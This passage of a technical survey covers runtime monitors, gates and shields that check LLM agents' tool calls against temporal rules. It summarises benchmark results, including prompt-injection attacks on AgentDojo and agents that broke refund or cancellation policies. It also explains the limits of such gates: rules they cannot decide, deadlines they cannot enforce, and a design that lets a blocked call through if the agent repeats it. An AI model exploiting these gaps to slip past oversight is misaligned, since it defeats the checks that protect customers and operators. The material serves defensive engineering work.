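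Each assumption and each guarantee corresponds to its own automaton. Counters stay outside the automata, which would otherwise need a new state for every possible total. While the agent runs, ContrAgent keeps the part of each formula that still has to be satisfied and simplifies it after every action, instead of constructing the full automata. For R2, this remainder becomes "true" after a successful check and "false" after a refund without one. The computation per call therefore doesn't grow with the length of the session. However, when a formula is more complicated, ContrAgent may recognize a permanent violation late, possibly after an irreversible action has gone through.

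When ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the call from the trace and sends the agent a message that can name the required next step, such as "call check_policy first". The same checker can replay a finished session and grade it. Xiao and colleagues prove that blocking and grading agree on safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected in a finite trace, as long as the assumption held. A shop can therefore test a new rule on last month's sessions before letting it block real refunds. ContrAgent also checks a tool's result before passing it to the agent, but, as with ToolGate, this check comes too late to stop the call.

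### How well ContrAgent worked

Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. They ran 40 tasks in each area with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The policy permitted some of the tasks and forbade others:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
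| Agent without the policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the policy in the prompt made the agent refuse many legitimate requests, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

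The same contracts did less well on recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models. They flagged about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs, but only 54.7% of the 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts don't cover, so the 98% in the live test is probably a poor guide to the miss rate elsewhere. False alarms were rare. The contracts flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models and at most 4.5% for the other four.

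The other three tests used only recorded runs. On AgentDojo, which hides attackers' instructions in the results of tool calls, ContrAgent blocked actions whose target came from a tool's output and wasn't legitimate for the task. For GPT-4o, this cut the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. But ContrAgent took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have. Contracts learned from the attacks themselves cut the share of successful attacks to 0.79%, but Xiao and colleagues scored them on those same attacks. Across the 22 models in this test, most of the attacks ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted the agent to give a particular answer.

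R-Judge tests whether an evaluator can tell safe from unsafe agent behavior in 571 records. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its warnings were correct. Its combined score was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. The cases it missed depended on the meaning of a text rather than on a procedure.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model could complete the same task four times without breaking a rule on τ²-bench, the benchmark on which Soteria's agent cancelled flights without the required check. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state all four times on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it did not follow the rules all four times on any of them. Nearly all the runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of fully compliant tasks rises to between 19% and 59%.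 The contracts covered only the 37 policy rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that depend on facts in the database.

ContrAgent's checks are fast. On a laptop, the median check took 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo and 0.59 milliseconds on τ²-bench, where ContrAgent evaluated 43 contracts per call. The model-based filters in the AgentDojo comparison took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

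### AgentSpec: triggers, predicates and enforcement

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which He and colleagues compared with Soteria, has a simpler design. Each rule has three parts: a trigger, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. A money transfer triggers one of the rules, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider its plan.

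AgentSpec has no temporal operators. A programmer could still enforce R2 with a function that searches the session for an identity check, but the ordering requirement would then be in ordinary code, which a tool that looks for conflicts between temporal formulas couldn't analyze.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agents, naming the software frameworks but not the models. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these. The share flagged was 91% after excluding two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the risk. The researchers, acting as the user, then approved 58 of the flagged programs as harmless. For a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The vehicle obeyed the law in all eight driving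 scenarios. Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so the results show how well rules can work when the risks are known in advance. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of risky code in cases it hadn't seen, but some of them were too crude. To prevent spills, it banned the robot from pouring anything, which also ruled out watering a houseplant.

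### Agent-C: steering the model towards a compliant call

When a monitor blocks a call, the agent has to work out what to do instead. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the model is still choosing its call. A rule might require that, before the agent reads an order, it has successfully looked up the customer by email and that the order belongs to that customer. The last condition prevents a check on one customer from giving the agent access to another customer's data. Agent-C tests this condition by querying the shop's records, on the assumption that no other program is changing them at the same time.

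For each proposed call, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether any continuation of the trace after that call could satisfy the rules. If none could, the call would cause a permanent violation, so Agent-C rejects it. With an open-weight model, Agent-C discards the text of the call and has the model generate another from the same point. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose enough of the generation process for this, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again. If the model fails to produce a compliant call within a set number of attempts, it receives an error message and no call goes out.

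Kamath and colleagues used the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and added 34 tasks in which a customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. With Agent-C, every model followed the specified policies in every run. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29% of the adversarial shop tasks. In one case, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account although the customer had paid by card.

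Overall task success also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success means completing the task without breaking the policy, so some of the rise comes from turning violations into compliant runs. The overall figures are too high to be averages of the ordinary tasks alone, so the separate results are a better guide. GPT-5 went from 71.0% to 73.6% on ordinary shop tasks, a difference not much larger than the variation between trials, and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks. The gate probably didn't make these agents less useful, but the evidence that it made them more useful is weaker.

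Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, writing the AgentSpec rules themselves. With the largest Qwen3 model, AgentSpec reached 84% compliance and 37% success on ordinary shop tasks, compared with 100% and 53% for Agent-C. On airline tasks, AgentSpec succeeded slightly more often (39% against 36%) but reached only 79% compliance. Agent-C was slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task with this model, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without any gate.

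Newer systems mix these approaches. *MENTOR* (2026) combines temporal rules with limits on arguments, and either gives the agent written advice or suppresses unsafe calls during generation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of formulas to gate calls, grade runs and train models. One of its settings blocks a violating call with a warning but allows it if the agent repeats it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. It would be a poor way to protect an irreversible action, because the agent could still take the action by repeating the call.

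### How far to trust the numbers

Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies, including AgentSpec and Agent-C, and graded the evidence for the field's main claims using GRADE, a method from medicine. They started each claim at "high" and lowered it one level for each of these problems they found: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. The lowest grade, "very low", means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

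One of the seven claims with this grade is that runtime enforcement achieves 100% compliance in closed domains. It rests only on AgentSpec and Agent-C, and it lost a level for every problem except conflicting results. The deduction for weak studies seems harsh for Agent-C, since Kamath and colleagues released their code, tested models from three developers and reported the variation between trials. Even without that deduction, the claim would only reach "low". Two studies on simulated tasks can't establish how often a gate would fail in a real shop, where customers make requests that nobody anticipated.

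ContrAgent isn't among the 38 studies. It adds a wider range of tasks, but three of its four tests used recordings, in which no agent could react to being blocked.

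## Which rules a monitor can decide and a gate can enforce

A gate can stop a refund that would violate R2, but for R3 it can only request the missing notice. No gate could do better, because at the moment of payment a refund that the shop will follow with a notice looks the same as one that it won't. It helps to sort such rules by whether a monitor can ever reach a final verdict on the rule, and whether a gate can prevent every violation without interfering with an agent that complies. A rule may meet only one of these conditions. For example, a monitor can report a missed deadline that no gate could have prevented.

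### Traces that settle a rule

A monitor observes only the beginning of a run, called a prefix. A prefix is bad for a rule if every possible continuation violates the rule, and good if every possible continuation satisfies it. The monitor reports "permanently violated" on a bad prefix and "permanently satisfied" on a good one. Under R2, a refund without an identity check completes a bad prefix, and a successful check completes a good one.

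A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. R1 and R2 are safety properties, and so is R5 if the trace records which rows a deletion removed. A rule is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it, so no bad prefix exists. An example is "the agent eventually sends a notice." Sending the notice satisfies this rule permanently, but no finite wait violates it, because the agent could still send the notice later.

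If a trace has no end, a monitor can never decide whether it satisfies R3. After any finite prefix, even one with a thousand prompt notices, the run will satisfy R3 if the shop sends one more notice and never issues another refund, but violate it if the shop issues one more refund and never sends another notice. Both continuations are always possible, so R3 has no good or bad prefixes.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's standard method for building monitors gives the same answer. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) explains that the method translates the formula and its negation into automata. One automaton accepts the finite traces that can still go on to satisfy the rule, and the other accepts those that can still violate it. The monitor runs them side by side. If only one still accepts, the verdict is final, and if both do, the verdict is "unknown". For R3, both accept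 every trace, so the monitor always reports "unknown".

If the trace ends and the monitor can detect that it has ended, the monitor can decide every rule. If a shop closes each refund case at midnight, its monitor can decide R3 for that case then, but only after the shop has paid the refund.

### What counts as monitorable

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a rule monitorable after a given trace if some finite continuation would lead to a final verdict. Later authors defined monitorability for the rule alone. Some required that a final verdict remain possible after every trace, while others required only that it be possible after at least one.

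Ferrando and Cardoso give an example of a rule that is monitorable under the lenient definition but not under the strict one. A rover inspects a nuclear facility where radiation is low at first. If it then meets high radiation, it must eventually go to be decontaminated. If it meets medium radiation, it must keep returning to inspect the storage tanks forever. A monitor can decide that the rover satisfied the rule once it goes to be decontaminated after high radiation, but it can never reach a verdict after medium radiation, because the rover could always stop inspecting later or start again.

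Other researchers use a narrower definition than either, and accept only rules for which a monitor can detect every violation. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, argue that monitorability is a matter of degree and that each definition should state what its monitors guarantee. They also found that a frequently cited definition, which its authors believed to cover only safety properties and their mirror image, admits rules such as "success occurs infinitely often", on which no monitor can reach a final verdict. Their levels can be applied to the examples here:

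| Guarantee | What the monitor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Never gives a wrong final verdict, but may never give one | R3 |
| Informative | Reaches a final verdict on at least one trace | The rover's rule |
| Persistently informative | Can still reach a final verdict, whatever has happened so far | "The agent never deletes an account and eventually sends a notice" |
| Violation-complete | Detects every violation | R2 |
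| Complete | Detects every violation and every success | Only rules that all runs satisfy or that none do |

The third example is probably the most likely to mislead a user, because its monitor seems to work when it reports a deletion but will never report a missing notice. Violation-complete monitors exist for exactly the safety properties. The last row is so restrictive because a run might end before the agent does anything. If that empty run satisfies the rule, a complete monitor must accept it immediately, and because final verdicts can't change, it must then accept everything that follows.

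Many tools reject a rule if its monitor could get stuck. Ferrando and Cardoso propose keeping such rules and adding a fourth verdict, "give up". For each monitor state where the verdict is unknown, their program checks whether a final verdict is still reachable. The rover's monitor keeps working after high radiation but returns "give up" after medium radiation. A monitor for R3 returns "give up" before the first refund. This is more useful than an endless "unknown" because the shop then knows it has to protect the customer another way.

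*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) proves that every rule has a best safety approximation, the strictest safety property that the rule implies. A monitor for the approximation detects exactly the violations that a monitor for the original rule could detect. Suppose the shop combines R1 and R3 into "refunds never exceed the sum paid, and a notice follows every refund". The best safety approximation of the combined rule is R1. The best safety approximation of R3 alone allows everything. A gate that enforces the approximation misses no violation that a monitor could have detected, but an agent can pass the gate and still break the original rule.

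### Rules that compare several runs

R4 forbids emails that reveal another customer's personal data, which a program has trouble judging from the wording. The shop could try a more precise rule that the email must not depend on any other customer's data. If the agent would have written the same email whatever another customer's record contained, the email can't have disclosed anything from that record. But checking this rule requires knowing what the agent would have written if the record had been different, and a single trace shows only what it did write.

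Theorists call a rule about a set of runs a hyperproperty. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) shows that what a monitor can prove about such a rule depends heavily on the rule's form. If the rule says that all pairs of runs must agree in some respect, a monitor can prove a violation by finding two runs that disagree, but it can't prove compliance from any number of runs that agree. The shop could run the agent twice on the same request, changing only the neighbor's record, and compare the two emails. This is safe because an email is only a draft until somebody sends it.

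The comparison is less conclusive when the agent uses a language model, because the model may word the same message differently from one run to the next. A more tolerant rule would require, for every run, another run with different neighbor data that produces the same email. Stucki and colleagues prove that for a large class of rules of this form, no finite set of observations can show whether the rule holds. A match for an unmatched run may still appear later, and even if every run so far has a match, the next one may not. They suggest telling the monitor which runs the system can produce, which they determine by analyzing the program's code, but this is much harder to do for a language model.

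Comparing repeated runs of the agent also requires controlling what changes between them. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) describes a server that must never reach a state where it could either answer a query or allocate more memory. In one run, it receives a query and answers it. In another, it receives a query and allocates memory. Together, these runs prove a violation if receiving a query always leads to the same state. Otherwise, the server may have been in a different state each time. For the shop, this means fixing the model's random choices and the results of its tools, so that the neighbor's record is the only difference between runs.

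Even then, the rule is stricter than R4. The statement "The last ring in your size has just been sold" depends on another customer's order but does not disclose anyone's identity.

A gate that reads one trace can only enforce a substitute for such a rule. The computer scientist Fred Schneider noted in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that monitors meant to stop information leaking enforce some stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The shop's version might forbid the agent to send email after it has opened another customer's record. This rule is a safety property and easy to enforce, but it would also block many harmless emails.

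### From stopping a program to editing its actions

Schneider's main result is that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program and stopping it when the next step would violate a rule. The monitor has no information about later steps, and the program may end after any step, so the monitor must reject every trace that doesn't comply yet, even if later steps would have made it comply.

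*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. Enforcement must be sound, meaning that the resulting run always satisfies the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor leaves the behavior of a compliant program unchanged. Without transparency, enforcement would usually be trivial. For example, a gate could keep refunds from exceeding the sum paid by blocking every action.

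Their monitor, the edit automaton, can suppress actions and insert them later. To enforce R3, it holds the refund and lets the agent continue as if the payment had gone out. When the agent sends the notice, the monitor releases both. If the notice never comes, the monitor never sends the refund. This method works for any rule where a compliant unending run keeps reaching points at which the run so far complies, provided that a program can recognize those points and doing nothing is allowed. Database transactions and the staging systems that engineers build for agents work in much the same way.

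Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply, because the reply comes only if the email has really been sent. Similarly, a shop's monitor can hold a refund until the agent writes a notice, but not until the customer's bank confirms that the money has arrived.

The other obstacle is overlap. Suppose each refund needs its own notice, and the agent always issues the next refund before sending the notice for the last one: refund 1, refund 2, notice 1, refund 3, notice 2, and so on. Every customer gets a notice, but after the first refund, a notice is always outstanding, so the monitor would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues found this problem in a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. The shop could release each refund together with its own notice, but this would change the order of the agent's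 actions. The change probably wouldn't matter to the customers, though it violates the strictest form of transparency.

### The theorem for irreversible actions

An edit automaton must be able to hold an action back. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a gate can still enforce if it must decide on each action immediately and can never take it back. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. It knows which actions have already gone through, and it gets correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer has passed the identity check.

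Call a trace viable if it contains no bad prefix, so that the agent can still comply. (Ray calls such traces good prefixes, using the term more broadly than above.) The theorem covers every rule that at least one run satisfies. A gate can enforce such a rule soundly and transparently if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- The gate's rule language is expressive enough to recognize the viable traces.

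If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the trace and blocks any action that would make the trace no longer viable. The gate never blocks a compliant agent, because a compliant agent never proposes such an action.

The other direction shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule isn't a safety property, some unending run violates it without ever completing a bad prefix. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of that run one at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, are also the beginning of some compliant run. A transparent gate must not interfere with that compliant run, and the two runs are identical up to this point, so the gate has to allow the action. It therefore allows the entire violating run, which means it isn't sound. The second condition holds because the gate itself recognizes the viable traces, which are exactly the ones it lets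 through unchanged.

Ray's written proof contains a slip at this point. It starts from a violating run with no bad prefix, then concludes that the run must have one. The slip comes from defining a gate as sound if it never completes a bad prefix. Under that definition, a gate that allowed everything would enforce R3. The proof works if soundness has its usual meaning, that the resulting run satisfies the rule.

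Ray's own example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. R3 has the same structure, with a refund and a notice. Consider two agents that both begin by proposing a refund. One will send the notice afterwards and the other will do nothing more:

| Decision on the refund | Agent that will send the notice | Agent that won't |
|---|---|---|
| Gate allows it | Complies | Violates R3 |
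| Gate blocks it | Customer loses a legitimate refund | No violation |
| Editor holds it until the notice | Refund and notice both go out | Refund never goes out |

The gate has the same information in both columns, so it must make the same decision, and either decision is wrong for one of the agents. Ray proves that choosing at random doesn't help. Substituting another action doesn't help either, because any real change to the refund would interfere with the compliant agent. Referring the decision to a person who always returns a safe action is a special case of substitution, so it doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

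Many of the rules that people want for irreversible actions, including spending limits, permissions and required checks, are safety properties, so the theorem does not rule them out. It also allows gates that are sound but not fully transparent. For example, the shop could forbid a second refund while the notice for an earlier one is missing. This would sometimes delay a legitimate refund, but at most one refund at a time could lack its notice.

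A more serious limitation is the assumption that the gate's questions always get correct answers. That assumption is reasonable for "has this customer passed the identity check?" but not for "does this email contain personal data?" Ray separately uses statistics to handle answers that may be wrong.

### Checking the rules themselves

Before a shop switches on a new rule, it wants to know whether the rule can ever block anything, because a rule that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero.

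The proof uses the two-counter machine, a computer that has only these operations but can carry out any computation. Ray turns each machine into a rule. Whenever the agent takes a certain action, the rule's automaton performs one step of the machine's program, and the agent violates the rule if the machine halts. A program that could tell whether any such rule can ever be violated could therefore tell whether any two-counter machine halts, which is impossible. A gate could still enforce the rule easily, because it would only have to perform one step per action.

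Ray also describes a restricted language in which a program can always find the answer, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, though it may take a very long time. In this language, counters can only go up, rules can compare them only with fixed numbers, and one customer's counters don't affect another's. The language can express spending limits for each recipient, daily quotas, authentication before access, and "send nothing after the user revokes access". The last rule needs only a flag that the revocation sets.

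Spending limits can be analyzed with a finite number of values, even though totals can grow forever and the number of customers is unlimited. Suppose that no customer may receive more than 80 euros in refunds, and that refunds are in whole euros. Once a customer's total passes 80, its exact size no longer matters, so the analysis needs only the values from 0 to 81, with 81 standing for every total above the limit. Analyzing one customer is enough, because customers don't affect each other, and any sequence of refunds that breaks the limit for one customer would also break it if the shop had no others.

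This language can't quite express R1, because R1's limit is the sum paid, which varies by order. A gate can still enforce R1 by looking up both numbers. But to get Ray's guarantee that a program can analyze the shop's rules, the shop has to use a fixed limit, such as 80 euros per order.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The obvious repair for R3 is a deadline, such as "the shop sends a notice within 24 hours of every refund". Schneider makes the same point about access to shared resources, where "nobody waits forever" becomes a safety property only when the rule sets a maximum wait. With the deadline, a refund followed by 24 hours without a notice is a bad prefix, and a monitor can report the violation as soon as the time is up.

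Since the new rule is a safety property, Ray's theorem might seem to imply that a gate can enforce it. But the theorem assumes that every event in the trace is an action that the gate can block, and no gate can block the passage of time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore distinguish between events that a gate can control and events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

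- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must be followed by a delivery within three time units.

Both rules are safety properties, but a gate can enforce only the one about logins. A login that comes too soon would violate that rule, and the gate can refuse logins until enough time has passed. The system still complies with the delivery rule after three clock ticks without a delivery, but the fourth tick violates it, and the gate can't prevent that tick. In general, a gate can enforce a rule only if it controls the event that completes each violation.

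The notice deadline has the same structure as the delivery rule. The shop violates it once 24 hours pass without a notice, and blocking refunds, deletions or other emails would not prevent that. A gate can, however, enforce a daily limit on refunds. Although the clock determines which day a refund counts toward, only a refund can break the limit, and the gate can block it.

A program can check in advance whether a gate could enforce a rule written as a finite automaton or a temporal formula. Basin and colleagues prove that this check takes more memory in the worst case when the formula has time limits, and that no program can do it for every rule that needs an unlimited stack, such as "after a failure, undo every step in reverse order". A shop could therefore find out that its notice deadline is unenforceable before it relies on a gate.

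A deadline also changes what the rule means. A notice that arrives after 25 hours satisfies R3 but violates the new version. A short deadline will give staff many alarms about notices that were on their way, while a long one will make customers wait longer before anyone learns that something has gone wrong. A late alarm is still valuable here because a person can easily repair the violation by sending the notice.

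To prevent the violation, something has to send the notice if the agent doesn't. The gate could send a standard message itself after 23 hours, but it would need the edit automaton's power to insert actions, a working mail server, and enough information to write a correct message. The shop could instead require the notice before the refund. The rule would then be a safety property of the same kind as R2, and a gate could enforce it exactly. But if the payment failed afterwards, the customer would already have an email saying the money was on its way.

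## Shields that look ahead to avoid dead ends

Suppose the shop owes a customer a refund by the end of Friday, and on Wednesday the agent proposes to delete the customer's account. The deletion breaks no rule, but the refund tool needs the account to find out where to send the money, so the agent could no longer pay in time. The shop would then be in a dead end, a state in which no rule has been broken yet but the agent cannot prevent a violation.

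A monitor automaton wouldn't detect this on Wednesday, because it tests whether some continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule, and "delete the account, then issue the refund on Thursday" is such a continuation. The rule doesn't specify that the refund would fail once the account is deleted. To exclude this continuation, a gate needs a model of how each action changes the environment. A gate that uses such a model to block actions leading to dead ends is called a shield.

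A programmer who thought of this case could give the deletion tool a precondition that the customer has no outstanding refund. Shields are more useful for dead ends nobody has thought of, because a program can derive every dead end from the rule and the model.

### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error and will try harmful actions unless something stops it. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, before anything has gone wrong.

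To apply their method to the refund, suppose the agent takes one action a day, which can be to refund, wait or delete the account, and that a refund always succeeds if the account exists. The construction has five steps:

1. Write the rule as an automaton. Here it counts the days and moves to *Violated* if Friday ends without a refund.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, which is a second, simplified automaton. Here it records whether the account exists and that a refund fails without one. It can leave out anything that doesn't matter to the rule, but it must include every way in which the real environment might respond.
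3. Combine the two into a safety game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses responses, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches *Violated*.
4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, however the environment responds. A program starts with all states except the violations, removes every state in which each available action might lead out of the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
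5. In each state, allow exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

In the example, the program first removes the state "Friday, no account, refund outstanding", because the day then ends without a refund whatever the agent does. It next removes the same state on Thursday, because that state can only lead to the Friday one. The shield therefore lets the agent refund or wait on Wednesday and Thursday, but only refund on Friday. It blocks the deletion until the refund has gone out.

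The shield can enforce this refund deadline because "wait" is an action in the model, and the shield can refuse it on Friday. But no gate can stop time from passing, so if the agent crashes on Friday morning, the customer gets the money only if the shield can issue the refund itself.

Dead ends can be much less obvious than this. Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while a valve is open, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because up to 6 liters could flow in before the valve can close again.

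Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way prevents every violation, and that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won, and neither guarantee holds any longer. For example, a shield built for PocketOS on the belief that backups survive the deletion of a volume would have allowed the request to delete the production volume. Its model wouldn't have treated the deletion as a dead end, because the agent could always restore the volume from a backup.

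### Offering a menu or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield acts afterward and replaces the agent's choice only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. A post-posed shield works with an existing agent that wasn't designed to use one.

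For an agent that calls tools, a menu could leave out the deletion tool while a refund is outstanding. But a refund call also contains an amount and an order number, and no menu could list every combination, so it is more practical to check each call after the agent writes it.

When Alshiekh and colleagues' shield corrects an action and several alternatives are safe, it substitutes an arbitrary one. In the shop, that could mean paying out money when the agent had proposed something else. The shield can't always default to waiting, because waiting isn't safe on Friday. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) steer a robot with shields that substitute the safe command closest to the original, but they note that choosing the best replacement is still an open problem. Deletions and refunds lack the natural measure of distance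 that speeds and steering angles have.

The original experiments used small learning programs in simulated worlds. A car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but never crashed with one. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. In the water tank experiment, learners with a shield found the best way to save energy considerably sooner. Each shield with a reported computing time took at most about 2 seconds to compute. The method requires a model of how the world works. The researchers could write one for these simulations, but they named this requirement as the method's main drawback.

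### Limiting the probability of a violation

Real payments sometimes fail. If the abstraction includes this possibility, the environment can make every attempt fail, and the agent can't be sure of winning from any state with an outstanding refund. A classical shield would then have no safe action to offer. A probabilistic shield instead limits the probability of a violation.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation within the next k steps if the agent takes that action and then always acts as safely as possible. They describe two ways to set a limit:

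- An absolute threshold λ allows an action if its risk is at most λ. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only the safest one.
- A relative threshold δ, between 0 and 1, allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action.

Suppose it is Thursday, so two attempts at the refund remain, and each succeeds with probability 0.9. If the agent tries now, the shop misses the deadline only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The risk rises to 0.1 if the agent waits, because only Friday's attempt remains, and to 1 if it deletes the account.

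| Action on Thursday | Risk | Absolute threshold λ = 0.05 | Relative threshold δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the refund | 0.01 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wait | 0.1 | Blocked | Allowed, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Delete the account | 1 | Blocked | Blocked |

If Thursday's attempt fails, the safest action on Friday is to try again, at a risk of 0.1. This exceeds 0.05, but the shield has to make an exception and allow the safest action, because blocking the last attempt would guarantee the violation.

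The figure of 0.01 also assumes that the two attempts fail independently. If a failure on Thursday means that the customer's card has expired, Friday's attempt will fail too, and the true risk is close to 0.1 even if the agent acts now.

### Why a limit on each step doesn't limit the whole run

A probabilistic shield evaluates each action from the current state and does not count the risks the agent has already taken. For example, if an agent handles 20 customers and takes a 0.04 risk of a violation with each, every risk is below a threshold of 0.05. But the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

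The same can happen within a single task. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, models the probability of each result of each action.) In each of the first two steps, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one with a 0.1 chance of disaster. The last step carries a 0.1 chance whatever the agent does. A risky action in either of the first two steps, followed by the safest possible behavior, has a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 allows it both times. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

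An ideal shield would keep the risk of the whole run below a limit and never interfere with an agent that already stays below it. Classical shields do both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

In their proof, a coin toss leads to state A or state B, and in each the agent can choose between a harmless action and certain disaster. Suppose the limit on total risk is 0.5. An agent that would choose disaster in only one state has a risk of exactly 0.5, so the shield must not interfere with it. Since that state could be either A or B, the shield has to allow disaster in both, but then it also allows an agent that would choose disaster in both, whose risk is 1. The shield fails because each run reaches only one state and gives it no information about what the agent would have done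 in the other, whereas a gate in Ray's theorem about irreversible actions fails because it lacks information about what the agent will do later.

For irreversible actions, the sensible choice is to enforce the limit, even though the shield will sometimes block an agent that would have stayed within it. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, and in their tests it was as restrictive as a classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and deducts each risk from a budget, but it can let the agent exceed the limit.

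Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, fall between these. They stay within the limit but couldn't allow any more behavior without breaking it. In the coin example, one saturated shield allows disaster in A but never in B. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approach one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. A program then goes through recorded choices one at a time and adds each to the allowed set if even the worst agent permitted by the enlarged shield would stay within the limit.

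A shield can also learn in this way while it is in use, but only if its changes are made between runs. If it could add choices during a run, the agent might reach A, and the shield might allow disaster there because the risk is within the limit. In another run from the same starting point, the agent might reach B, and the shield might allow disaster there for the same reason. Each decision is correct by itself, but together they allow an agent that chooses disaster in both states, which exceeds the limit.

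Heck and colleagues compared their shields with a common step-by-step design. In one test, a device tried to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. An agent that ignored safety failed with probability 0.479, above the limit of 0.05. The step-by-step shield allowed all of its actions, so the probability stayed at 0.479. The shield built from recorded choices lowered it to 0.050 while allowing 84.8% of the agent's actions, compared with 77.1% for a classical shield.

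In one of the drone-delivery tests, also with a limit of 0.05, the new shield allowed 25.6% of actions, while the classical one allowed 16.0%. But in most tests, the new shield needed around 40,000 construction steps to approach its best performance, and its guarantee requires complete knowledge of the environment's probabilities.

### Shields that compute and adapt during the run

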